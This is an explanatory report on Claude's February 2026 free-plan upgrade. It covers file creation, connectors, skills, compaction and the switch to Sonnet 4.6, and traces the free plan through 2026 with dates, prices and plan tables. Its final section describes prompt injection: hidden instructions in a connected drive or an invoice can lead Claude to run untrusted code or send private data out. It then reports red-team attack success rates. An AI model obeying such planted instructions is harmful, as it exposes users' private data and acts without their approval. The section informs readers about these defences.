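# Claude's free plan upgrade and Sonnet 4.6, February 2026

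## Claude's free plan and model range before February 2026

Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021. On 17 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made it the default model for free users and subscribers to Pro, the cheapest paid plan. Six days earlier, it had opened several tools to free users: file creation, connectors to outside services, reusable sets of instructions called skills, and compaction, which summarises the early part of a long conversation so that it can continue. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, also lists these tools, and much of the coverage treats the two steps as one.

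How much the change widened access to models near the best then on sale depends on what free users already had in January 2026. So does its effect on competition with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Describing that starting point requires a few terms.

### Tokens, limits and prices

Language models process text in tokens, which are often a short word or part of one. A Claude token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. OpenAI's tokens are slightly longer. By the rules of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, 100 of them make about 75 words, or one paragraph, which would take roughly 115 tokens in Claude.

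The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory. Claude's standard window is 200,000 tokens, or about 130,000 English words, the length of a long novel. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, every question and answer stays in the window, so the total grows with each turn. If each question takes 100 tokens and each answer 400, the history holds 10,000 tokens after twenty exchanges, and the model has to process all of them again to answer the twenty-first question. Developers can use a larger window. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, noted that the new model could take a million tokens in a beta version, at a higher cost. The larger window matters little in ordinary chat, since Engadget's *Claude AI* in June 2026 gave 200,000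 tokens as the limit on every paid plan below Enterprise, the plan for large organisations.

A usage limit caps how much an account can use Claude in a given period. On the free plan the period is five hours, and Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage* gives no fixed number of messages because the allowance varies with demand. For Pro subscribers, the number also depends on the length of the messages, attached files and conversation so far, and on the model or feature in use, according to Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*. A request for a synonym and a request to summarize an attached sixty-page contract are each one message, but the second uses hundreds of times as many tokens.

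The API price is what developers pay to connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic sets it per million tokens and charges more for output than for input. Sonnet's price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A developer who sends a 2,000-token report and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays 0.6 cents for the report and 1.5 cents for the summary, or 2.1 cents in total. People who chat with Claude in the app never see this price, but it is the closest public measure of what a given amount of use is worth.

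The default model is the one that answers unless the user picks another. On 18 February, new chats defaulted to Sonnet 4.6 for both Pro subscribers and free users. Pro subscribers could switch to a larger model, Opus 4.6, but free users had no access to Opus. The number of messages a user can send depends on the plan's usage limit and on which model answers, since larger models use up the limit faster.

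### Haiku, Sonnet and Opus

In January 2026 Anthropic sold Claude in three size classes, and the number after each name marked the generation. The release dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the prices come from the version of its *Pricing* page before Opus 4.6.

| Class | Model in January 2026 | Release date | API price, input/output | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
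| Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | $1/$5 | Fastest and most cost-efficient |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | $3/$15 | Balance of intelligence, cost and speed |
| Opus | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | $5/$25 | Most intelligent |

Opus 4.6 became Anthropic's best public model on 5 February and still was when Sonnet 4.6 came out twelve days later.

AI companies sell models in several sizes because a model that can handle the hardest tasks is slow and expensive for easier ones. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says its classes differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, with corresponding differences in price and speed. They do not specialise by subject. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, a guide for app users, suggests Haiku for summarising an article, Sonnet for debugging code and Opus for working through a difficult research paper and critiquing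 its methods. It also says that Opus uses up an account's limit fastest and Haiku slowest. Developers also combine the sizes, for example by having Sonnet 4.5 plan a job and divide it among several copies of Haiku 4.5 working at the same time.

The price per token can be a poor guide to the price of a finished task. Anthropic advises developers to start with its most intelligent generally available model because, it says, a stronger model often needs fewer attempts and less reasoning to get a task right. That advice dates from later in 2026, when the range had a fourth, larger class called Fable. It is more useful to developers, who pay by the token, than to free users, who cannot choose the larger models.

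The classes also overlap from one generation to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model matched the coding performance of Sonnet 4, which had been state of the art five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. The price of Opus also fell, from $15/$75 for Opus 4.1 to $5/$25 for Opus 4.5. Opus had once cost developers five times as much as Sonnet, but by January 2026 it cost less than twice as much. The price gap between the models reserved for subscribers and those on the free plan was therefore much smaller than it had been the previous summer.

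### What a free account was at the end of January

The default model on the free plan was very probably Sonnet 4.5, although the reports conflict. In October 2025 TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude Haiku 4.5 isn’t flashy* described Haiku 4.5 as the new default for all free users. The Verge first reported only that Haiku was available on free plans, then added an update saying that free plans did not default to it. The update survives in a copy of the item, The Verge Today's *Anthropic launches a new small model called Haiku 4.5*. This explicit correction deserves more weight than TechRadar's passing line, since somebody had a reason to check the point. Free accounts were certainly using Sonnet 4.5 by 11 February, when Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier as OpenAI prepares to stuff ads* named it as the model behind the newly free file creation.

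The free plan also included Haiku 4.5. Anthropic released it to all users on its first day, and the product page, Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, invited anyone to chat with it. TechRadar may have taken "available to everyone" to mean "default for everyone". Anthropic may also have given Haiku to some free users by default for a time, but no firm evidence supports this.

The size of the change depends on which model was the free default before. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 was a step of one version within the same class, after a little less than five months, whereas moving from Haiku 4.5 would also have been a step up in class. Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 as the best model in the world for coding and computer use. If it was the free default from then on, free users had already had what Anthropic considered its strongest coding model for eight weeks, until Opus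 4.5 surpassed it, and February 2026 was not the first time they reached the top of the range.

Anthropic offered three plans for individuals. The free plan covered web search, text and image analysis, and chat on the web, phones and desktop. Pro cost $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid annually, and added more usage, a wider choice of models, connectors, memory across conversations, and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Max started at $100 a month and offered everything in Pro with five or twenty times the usage. Anthropic said Pro gave at least five times the free plan's usage per session at peak hours, so the two levels of Max gave at least 25 and 100 times the free plan's usage at those hours.

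Anthropic's pricing page already listed file creation and code execution under Free, which conflicts with other records. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* had limited both to paid plans in September, and Engadget reported free file creation as new on 11 February. The page may have listed the features before they launched, or the entry may have meant a narrower feature. Pricing pages are weak evidence of when a feature reached users.

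### Frontier-level models and the three parts of access

A frontier-level model has test results close to those of the best publicly available model on the same date. Publicly available models include paid ones but not those offered only to selected organisations, such as Anthropic's Mythos models. The best model may come from any company, so the gap between Sonnet and Opus may be smaller than the gap between Sonnet and the best model.

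The definition needs a date because a model can stop fitting the description without changing. Engadget found that Sonnet 4.6 was still the free default in June 2026. By the middle of that month, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, none of which could bring free users closer to the top model. Companies have an interest in choosing an earlier date. In its launch post for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users preferred the new model to Opus 4.5, which it called "our frontier model from November", although Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

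How close Claude's free model came to the frontier varied from test to test. Four months before the February 2026 upgrade, an Anthropic spokesperson told the technology site VentureBeat that Haiku 4.5 made "near-frontier-level intelligence" free to all users. VentureBeat's *Anthropic is giving away its powerful Claude Haiku 4.5 AI for free* reports that the model solved 73.3% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, just behind the 74.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests complex command-line tasks, it scored 41.0%, nine points below Sonnet 4.5.

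Access here means which model answers, which tools it can use, and how much use the account allows. A limit of five messages a day lets a person do little more than try out a model, even one that is close to the best on every test. With generous limits but no tools, a person can ask the same model for a budget and get a good description of one, but must build the spreadsheet by hand.

Larger models use up the usage limit faster than smaller ones, and long files and conversations also count against it. A better model or a new tool can therefore leave a free user with fewer messages than before, unless the company raises the limit at the same time. In January Anthropic listed extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, as a Pro feature. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* advised developers that Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better at coding with extended thinking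 switched on. A subscriber could therefore get better work from Sonnet 4.5 than a free user could, and a test score obtained with extended thinking would have overstated the free version's performance.

Anthropic's announcements, release notes and help pages are the best source for dates, prices and plan contents, though they conflict in places and don't give a number for the free allowance. Benchmarks and blind comparisons show how a model compared with its rivals on a given date, subject to the caution about settings just mentioned. API prices can be used to estimate the value of a given amount of free use, but not what it cost Anthropic, which doesn't pay list price to run its own models.

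To assess competition, comparing the free plans of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini shows whether Anthropic's offer was unusual or only caught up with the others. Download and traffic figures show whether more people used Claude after the change, but they are poor evidence of why. In February, OpenAI was preparing to put ads into ChatGPT and Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude, so any rise that month has at least two possible explanations. Researchers can survey people about why they chose or left an assistant, if the sample includes enough Claude users.

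## What free users received, and on which dates

Anthropic opened the new tools to free users on Wednesday 11 February 2026 and announced the change in a post on X. Product Compass (2026), a newsletter for product managers, reproduces the post, which described file creation, connectors and skills as "all now available without a subscription". MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Gets More Free Features* reported the same day, citing Anthropic, that free users also had compaction, which the post did not mention. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier* also listed smaller additions, including interactive responses and better voice and image search.

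At that point free users were using Sonnet 4.5, which both outlets named as the model used for file creation. Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as the default on Tuesday 17 February.

### Why accounts merge the tools with the model

Anthropic announced the free tools before Sonnet 4.6, but they are commonly said to have arrived with it, probably because of one sentence near the end of the model's launch post. In it Anthropic wrote that it had moved the free tier to Sonnet 4.6, and that the tier "now includes file creation, connectors, skills, and compaction". Many readers had probably missed the earlier announcement and would have taken all of this as news. When the newsletter Product Compass compiled its list of Claude releases in March, the post about the free tools had 633,000 views on X, while the first post about Sonnet 4.6 had 7.54 million. Anthropic was also announcing releases very quickly,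 with 74 in the 52 days from 1 February by the newsletter's count.

The tools ran on the older model for six days before free users got Sonnet 4.6, so they did not depend on the new model, and anyone who tried file creation in those six days was using the older one. Monthly figures on downloads or traffic cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the model, because the two changes came so close together.

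### The sequence from February to October

Anthropic kept adding to the free plan for the rest of the year. It dates most of the changes in its release notes, which have no entry for 11 February. On 30 June it announced Sonnet 5 as the default for Free and Pro, and Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported the change the same day. The best evidence for Sonnet 5.5 comes from a user, Willison (2026), who reported in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* on launch day that the free tier ran on the new model and used that tier to build a web page. The date for Haiku 5.5 comes from *Claude Pricing* (2026), a guide by AI Toolbox, which sells a browser extension for Claude.

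| Date in 2026 | What free users received | Free default after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | File creation, connectors, skills and compaction | Sonnet 4.5 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 2 March | Memory, which carries information from one chat to later ones | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 12 March | Interactive charts and diagrams, in beta | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 |
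| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
| 29 October | Haiku 5.5, in place of Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |

Free users got each new Sonnet on the day Anthropic launched it. Sonnet 4.6 stayed the default for 133 days and Sonnet 5 for 90. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at an introductory API price of $2/$10, a third below that of Sonnet 4.6, and made that price permanent in August. Sonnet 5.5 costs the same.

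Tools took much longer than models to reach free users. File creation reached the free plan five months after its first preview. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, took about four months, and memory took a little over four months from its arrival on the Max plan. Interactive charts were an exception, as Anthropic released them on every plan at once on 12 March.

### Did some free users have file creation in January?

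On 30 January, twelve days before the announcement, Anthropic's pricing page already listed "Create files and execute code" under Free. Anthropic may have edited the page early, the line may have referred to a narrower feature, or some free users may already have had the tool.

A narrower feature is the least likely explanation. The same list has a separate line for generating code and visualising data, so the line about files must add something more. The wording of the line about files also closely matches "Code execution and file creation", the name of the setting that turns on the tool.

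Anthropic first offered its tool for creating and editing files to paying customers. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) records that the company previewed the tool for Max, Team and Enterprise customers on 9 September 2025. Pro subscribers got access on 29 September. On 21 October Anthropic added a note to the announcement that the tool was now generally available "for paid plans", which excluded free users.

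The help page for the tool confirms that this later changed, but gives only a rough idea of when. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* described file creation as available to all users, including those on the free plan, and switched on by default. In November Anthropic still offered it on every plan. These versions of the page fit a change on 11 February and one in January equally well.

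Blockchain News' *Latest Claude Update* (2026) says Anthropic announced in an X post on 26 January that it was opening file creation, skills and compaction to free users. If that date were right, the pricing page would have been accurate four days later. But the article comes from an aggregator, is padded with general market statistics, and describes much the same package that Anthropic announced in February. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for 26 January, but this is only weak evidence against the date, because they have none for 11 February either.

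The evidence for February is much better. Anthropic presented the tools as newly available in its post of 11 February. The same day, Engadget wrote that free users could create files "starting today", and MacRumors described the tools as features that used to require a paid plan. Neither outlet mentioned an earlier release to free users.

Anthropic's pricing page has also been wrong about a plan at least once. On 22 April 2026, it stopped listing Claude Code under Pro and showed it only under Max. Willison (2026) documented the change in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month*. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said the company was running a test on about 2% of new signups and that existing subscribers kept what they had. He later called the change to the public page a mistake. Anthropic reversed it within hours, but the Internet Archive had already saved a copy, which is misleading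 about what nearly all Pro subscribers had.

A similar test or an early edit could explain the line from January, but there is no direct evidence for either. All free users could create files from 11 February. A few may have been able to earlier, but no reliable source identifies them.

It is also somewhat unclear when free users received compaction. Anthropic introduced it in its apps on 24 November 2025, and the release note for that day doesn't limit it to paid plans. MacRumors reported it as an addition to the free plan in February. Some free users may therefore have had longer conversations before the February announcement.

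### The million-token context window

Anthropic opened its Sonnet 4.6 launch post by announcing a context window of one million tokens in beta, and said in the next paragraph that the model was now the default for free users. A reader could easily conclude that free users got the larger window. IBTimes UK's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Rolls Out as Default AI Model* encouraged this reading by describing the window under a heading about greater capacity at no extra cost, just before the news about the Free and Pro plans.

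Free users almost certainly did not get the larger context window in February. The beta was mainly for developers, who paid more to use it. Tom's Guide's *Claude just made two of its best features free* lists the free plan's context window as the standard 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic is unlikely to have given free users the million-token window in February, because even Pro subscribers did not get it automatically in March. On 13 March Anthropic took the window out of beta for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Product Compass described the change as applying to paid plans. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 with the large window became the default Opus model on Max, Team and Enterprise, but Pro subscribers had to opt in through a command for extra usage.

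On 25 November Anthropic listed a context window of "up to 1M" for every plan, including Free, noting that the size varies by model. AI Toolbox reports that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 both have million-token windows. Free users may therefore have received the larger window in the autumn, two generations of Sonnet after the launch that people associate with it. The listed figure is a maximum, so a free chat may have a smaller window.

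### Cowork

Cowork is an agent for office work. A user gives it a task and access to files on their computer, and it works through the steps on its own. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that Sonnet 4.6 was the default "in claude.ai and Claude Cowork" for people on the Free and Pro plans. Taken literally, this means free users had access to Cowork.

IBTimes UK repeated the claim, but Anthropic's release notes and plan tables suggest it is wrong. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview for Max subscribers on 12 January and extended it to Pro four days later. Its release notes list no extension to the free plan. The pricing grid that Willison examined in April showed Cowork on Pro and Max only. In September, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat for Pro and Max subscribers. The November plan table does not include handing off and scheduling tasks, Cowork's main use, in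 the free plan.

The sentence in the launch post was most likely shorthand for two plans and two products. Free users had Sonnet 4.6 in claude.ai, and Pro subscribers had it in both claude.ai and Cowork. Product Compass made a similar mistake about the February tools. It wrote in its summary that free users received file uploads, connectors and skills "in Cowork", but the Anthropic post it quotes directly below mentions file creation but does not mention Cowork. Free users got the tools in the ordinary Claude app.

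### What stayed behind the subscription

The February changes gave free users several features that had required a subscription, but most paid features stayed paid. Free users still could not choose Opus, use Claude Code or Cowork, or run Research, a mode in which Claude runs a long series of searches and writes up the results. They did not get memory between conversations until 2 March. Claude in Chrome, which lets the model act inside a web browser, was still limited to paying subscribers, all of whom had had access since December. Anthropic also kept its Excel and PowerPoint add-ins for paying customers, so free users could ask Claude to produce a finished spreadsheet but not to work inside Excel.

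The table below follows the free plan through the year. The late February column describes the plan after Sonnet 4.6 and before memory.

| Free plan | 30 January 2026 | Late February 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Very probably Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5.5 |
| Smaller model | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus | No | No | No |
| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
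| File creation | Listed, but probably not yet general | Yes | Yes |
| Connectors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skills | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | No | No | Yes |
| Research | No | No | No |
| Claude Code | No | No | No |
| Cowork | No | No | No |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | Up to 1 million, depending on the model |

Extended thinking, a Pro feature in January, is missing from the table because Anthropic's November page has no row for it.

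MacRumors found no sign that Anthropic had raised the free plan's usage cap along with the new tools. Free users could do more kinds of work in February, but apparently within the same cap.

### The free plan in November

By late November the free plan still included everything Anthropic added in February and had gained more features. It included voice mode, memory and private chats that Claude doesn't remember. It also included Claude Docs, Claude Slides and Claude Design, which Anthropic had built into ordinary conversations on 16 September. Free users could have up to five projects, which are workspaces for related chats and files.

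Free users could choose between Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic released five versions of Opus, from 4.6 to 5.5, and three of Fable during 2026, but the November table lists none of them for free users. Pro subscribers had Opus in their plan and could use Fable by buying usage credits on top of the subscription. Max subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable, as could subscribers to Ultra, a $200 plan that had replaced the larger version of Max.

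Anthropic did not sell usage credits to free users, so anyone who reached their usage limit in the middle of a task had to subscribe or wait for the limit to reset.

Anthropic seems to have divided free from paid features by how long Claude works on its own. Tools that help a person write or design something had mostly become free, while those in which Claude works alone for longer, such as scheduled tasks, Research and browsing in Chrome, stayed paid. Several new products were also paid, including one for science and one for spreadsheets. The spreadsheet product doesn't fit the division neatly, since a spreadsheet is as much a document as a slide deck is. In November, a free user could produce many of the same files as a subscriber, but with a smaller model and more supervision.

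The number of custom connectors on the free plan is less certain. A custom connector links Claude to a service that the user has set up or found independently, rather than one from Anthropic's directory. AI Toolbox puts the limit at one and credits Anthropic's pricing page, but on 25 November the comparison table on that page only marked connectors as included. The figure is plausible, since Anthropic also caps free projects, but its only source is a company that sells a product to Claude users. The limit would matter most to people who run their own software, since free users received ready-made connectors for services such as Slack, Notion and Canva in February.

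Sonnet 5.5 was very probably still the free default at the end of November. Anthropic's release notes, which run to 12 November, list no newer Sonnet, but they also omit Fable 5.2, which AI Toolbox dates to 9 November. AI Toolbox's list of current models from 20 November is better evidence, and Sonnet 5.5 is the newest Sonnet on it. Anthropic could have switched free users to Haiku 5.5, its much cheaper small model, but nothing suggests that it did. For developers, AI Toolbox gives 30 November as the date on which Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5, the model free users had at the start of the year.

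### Who used the tools, and why Anthropic opened them

These announcements and plan tables show what Anthropic offered, but not how many free users made a spreadsheet or connected a Slack account. Anthropic published no such figures with the February changes. Use probably differed a good deal between the tools. File creation is on by default, so a person who asks for a budget may get a file without knowing that the feature exists, but a connector does nothing until the user links an account. The view counts on X measure only how many times people saw an announcement.

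Anthropic's motive is also open to interpretation. MacRumors and Engadget linked the free tools to OpenAI's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT, but hedged with "appears" and "apparently". They had good grounds for the link, because the tools came two days after OpenAI said it was starting to roll out the ads, and Anthropic ended its announcement with "No ads in sight". Anthropic clearly wanted people to compare the two companies, and it may also have wanted more subscribers. Anthropic warns on its help page that creating files uses more of an account's limit than ordinary chat, so free users who came to rely on the new tools would reach their limits sooner and have more reason to pay.

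## How file creation, connectors, skills and compaction work

A language model produces only text, so it cannot itself open a folder, save a spreadsheet or send an email. When Claude appears to do one of these things, the model has written a request in a fixed format, and the app has carried it out and added the result to the conversation as text. Programmers call each action an app offers this way a tool. File creation, connectors and skills all depend on this exchange, and compaction deals with the text that builds up as a result.

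### File creation

The user describes the file in ordinary words. Anthropic gives the example of a monthly budget tracker with income, expense categories and automatic calculations for savings. Claude then writes a short program, for example in Python or JavaScript, that produces the file. For a spreadsheet, the program names the sheets, fills in the cells, enters the formulas and saves the result in Excel's format.

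The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic provides. It is separate from the user's computer, and no two users share one. Claude receives the program's output, including error messages, so it can correct a mistake and run the program again. The user then downloads the finished file from the chat or saves it to Google Drive. Claude can make Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, draw charts as images, and analyse data that the user uploads.

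Using code makes the arithmetic more reliable. A model can make a mistake when it adds up forty expenses itself, whereas a spreadsheet formula calculates the total and updates it when the user changes a figure. Claude can still write a formula that leaves out the last row, which gives a wrong total that looks right, or put a payment in the wrong category.

Uploads and downloads can be up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic also limits how long a task can run, how long a sandbox lasts and how much it can store. The sandbox helps with large files because it can hold far more than the context window. For example, a program can process thousands of rows and print only the totals, so only the totals use tokens. Anthropic describes a similar method for PDFs over 30 MB, which seems to conflict with its upload limit.

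On the free plan, the sandbox has network access by default, but only to a short list of approved addresses. Most of them supply free software packages, and the others are the code-sharing site GitHub and Anthropic's own services. A program can therefore install a missing component but cannot get today's exchange rate from a bank's website. Claude can look up the rate with its separate web search tool and write it into the program.

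### Connectors

With file creation alone, users have to type or upload the material. A connector lets Claude fetch it from a service where they already keep it.

Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Without a shared standard, every AI company has to build its own link to every service. Under MCP, the service runs a program called a server, and any AI app that follows the standard can use it. The server sends the app a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each. An online drive might offer one tool to search for files and another to return a file's contents. The app puts this list into the context window so that the model has a description of each tool it can use.

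To connect a service, the user picks it in Claude's settings, signs in on the service's own page and approves specific permissions, such as viewing files. The service then gives the Claude app a digital key instead of the user's password. The key covers only those permissions, and the user can cancel it later.

Suppose a choir's treasurer asks what the choir paid for its rehearsal hall in January. Claude writes a call to the search tool with the search words "hall invoice January". The app sends the call to the server with the key, and the server returns a list of matching files, each with a title and an ID. Claude writes a second call with the ID of the most likely file, receives the text of the invoice and answers the question. Both results stay in the context window, along with the list of tools. Anthropic describes tools and connectors as "token-intensive" and advises users to turn off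 those a conversation doesn't need.

These two calls only read from the drive. Other tools change something in the service or send something out of it. Mistakes with those tools can be more serious than a few seconds wasted on a search, because a sent email may be impossible to take back. The connector for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, could only search and read until 7 July 2026, when Anthropic added tools that send email, change calendar events and create or update files. Claude could still only read from Teams, Microsoft's chat service. Before anyone in an organisation can use the new tools, administrators have to approve the extra permissions and switch the tools on.

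MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an app can ask the user to confirm a call before making it. The labels are only as trustworthy as the server's developer, which matters most for connectors from outside Anthropic's directory.

### Skills

A connector gives Claude access to material, while a skill gives it instructions for a task. A skill is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with the skill's name and a short description of what it does and when to use it, followed by the full instructions. The folder can also hold templates, reference documents and scripts, which are small programs ready to run.

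Claude loads a skill in stages. At the start of a conversation, it sees only the name and description of each skill. If a request fits a description, Claude reads the rest of that skill's instruction file. It opens the skill's other files only when the instructions require them. It can also run a script without reading it, so that only the script's output enters the context window.

This saves a lot of space. Suppose a user has twenty skills, each with a description of 100 tokens and instructions of 3,000. The descriptions take 2,000 tokens, or 1% of a 200,000-token window. Loading all the instructions at the start would take 60,000 tokens, or 30%. But Claude has to choose skills from their descriptions alone, so it may overlook one described as "helps with money" when someone asks for a budget.

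Claude creates Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files using skills supplied by Anthropic, and users can add their own skills. In December 2025 Anthropic opened a directory of skills built by partner companies and made the skill format an open standard called Agent Skills. Free users can therefore take skills they write to other companies' assistants that support the standard, so skills do little to keep people on Claude.

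### Compaction

Files, search results and instructions all lengthen the conversation, which has to fit in the context window. When a chat reaches the limit, the user has to start a new one and explain the task again.

Compaction usually prevents a chat from running out of space in the context window. As the chat nears the limit, Claude summarises the earlier messages and continues with the summary in their place. The user may see a notice that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". When Anthropic introduced the feature in its apps in November 2025, it said that conversations could now be infinitely long, with some exceptions. One exception is a very large first message, which can fill the window before there is anything earlier to summarise.

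A summary will probably keep the aim of the work and the main decisions, but it is more likely to lose exact wording, rejected options and details that came up only once. Anthropic keeps the full chat history so that Claude can still refer to it, though Claude may have no reason to look for a detail that the summary omits.

Compaction in the chat app requires code execution to be on, the setting that also controls file creation. Anthropic does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that Claude uses the sandbox to look things up in the saved history, for instance by searching it as a file. A free user who turns off code execution as a precaution also loses compaction. They lose skills too, because Claude opens skill files in the sandbox.

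Anthropic's launch post for Sonnet 4.6 mentions two versions of compaction. One is the app feature included in the free tier. The other is "context compaction in beta", which Anthropic offered to developers for use in their own software. Both work on the same principle, but the app version was already twelve weeks old when Sonnet 4.6 came out.

### A choir budget from start to finish

The four tools often work together in one chat. Suppose the choir's treasurer has a free account in late February 2026 and keeps the choir's bank statements in an online drive. The committee wants every budget to use the same format, with fixed categories, whole pounds and a notes column, so the treasurer has put these rules and a blank template into a skill.

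The treasurer connects the drive and asks for a monthly budget spreadsheet for 2026 in the house format, using December's bank statement as a guide. Claude recognises the task from the skill's description and reads the instructions, which tell it to compare the new budget with the previous one. It finds the statement and the old budget on the drive and reads both. Then it writes a program that opens the template, fills in the categories and adds the formulas. The first run fails because the bank statement's dates are in an unexpected format. Claude reads the error message, corrects the program and runs it again, and she downloads the spreadsheet.

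The token counts below are illustrative, but they show how little of the conversation comes from the user.

| Text in the context window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The app's own instructions, lists of tools and descriptions of skills | 15,000 |
| The treasurer's request | 100 |
| The skill's instructions | 1,500 |
| Results of the drive search | 1,000 |
| December's bank statement | 12,000 |
| The previous budget | 4,000 |
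| The program, the error message and the corrected program | 4,000 |
| Claude's reply | 400 |
| Total | 38,000 |

The treasurer then asks Claude to base the figures on the whole of 2025. Eleven more statements add 132,000 tokens, bringing the total to 170,000. If each later change to the spreadsheet takes 2,000 tokens, she can make at most fifteen before the 200,000-token window is full. Compaction will start somewhat earlier because the app reserves part of the window for Claude's next answer. On a free account, she may well reach her usage limit first.

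After compaction, a summary of perhaps 5,000 tokens replaces the statements and the discussion. The spreadsheet still holds its figures, and Claude can read the skill again if it needs the house format. Facts that exist only in the chat are most at risk. Suppose the treasurer mentioned early on that a £240 payment from a member repaid a loan. If the summary leaves this out, Claude may count the payment as a donation when she asks for a chart of donations. She can prevent the mistake by having Claude record the fact in the notes column.

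She could also have made the chat last longer by uploading the statements as data files. A program in the sandbox could then have added them up without putting every line into the context window.

### Private data, outside text and the power to act

The choir's drive may also hold members' addresses and bank details, as well as documents from people the treasurer has never met, such as an invoice from a new supplier. Claude reads the invoice and her request as one stream of text, so if someone has hidden instructions in the invoice, Claude may follow them as if they came from her. This is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022, according to VentureBeat.

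Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes these attacks as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. An attacker can then try to make the model send the data out or do something the user never approved. One planted text can affect any AI agent that reads it, so attackers don't need to choose their victims.

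Free users already had web search in January, so their chats could contain text from strangers. But Claude could see little private data beyond what users pasted or uploaded, and it had few ways to act. In February, connectors gave it access to private accounts, and file creation gave it a computer with a network connection. These additions exposed free users to a risk that had mostly applied to subscribers.

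Anthropic warns of two main risks from file creation. Hidden instructions could make Claude run untrusted code in the sandbox, or read sensitive data from a connected source and send it elsewhere over the network. An attacker can reach only what Claude can access in that conversation through the user's messages, projects and active connections, but that can still be a lot if the user has connected a whole drive.

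To reduce the risk, Anthropic isolates each sandbox and runs a classifier that looks for signs of prompt injection and stops Claude's code if it finds any. Anthropic also prevents people on individual plans from publicly sharing chats that contain files Claude created.

Anthropic is more cautious with Personal Finance, a feature that lets paying customers in the United States link bank accounts to Claude. Once Claude has used the linked accounts in a chat, it may be unable to run code or create Office files and PDFs in that chat. Anthropic gives no reason, but the restriction separates very sensitive data from the sandbox. Bank statements that free users keep in a connected drive are not separated in this way.

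### How often attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6

Anthropic tested the model's resistance to attacks before release and published the results in its system card. For coding and computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, it used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model. Anthropic reported how often a single attempt succeeded and how many of the attacker's goals were achieved at least once in 200 attempts. For web browsing, it used its own attacker, which had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios.

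The table gives results without extended thinking, which was a Pro feature in early 2026, so they are the closest match to the free plan at that time. In each cell, the first figure is for the model alone and the second is for the model with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Lower figures are better.

| Successful attacks | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | 31.6% / 1.7% | 0.1% / 0.04% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
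| Coding, at least one of 200 attempts | 87.5% / 25.0% | 7.5% / 5.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 19.0% / 12.8% | 14.4% / 8.6% | 20.0% / 10.0% |
| Computer use, at least one of 200 attempts | 92.9% / 71.4% | 64.3% / 50.0% | 85.7% / 64.3% |
| Browser, share of all attempts | 16.23% / 0.46% | 0.29% / 0.08% | 0.49% / 0.08% |
| Browser, at least one of ten attempts | 49.36% / 2.06% | 1.29% / 0.51% | 2.83% / 0.77% |

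Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to attack than Sonnet 4.5, especially in coding and browsing. In the launch post, Anthropic called it a major improvement on its predecessor and similar to Opus 4.6. It resisted attacks better than Opus 4.6 in computer use and browsing without safeguards, and slightly worse in coding. With extended thinking on, no attack on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in the coding test.

Even with the safeguards, persistent attackers achieved half of their goals in computer use. The results are imprecise because the test had only 14 scenarios, so each one changes the result by seven percentage points. With extended thinking, attackers succeeded in six scenarios without the safeguards (42.9%) and seven with them (50.0%), a difference too small to show that the safeguards made Sonnet 4.6 worse.

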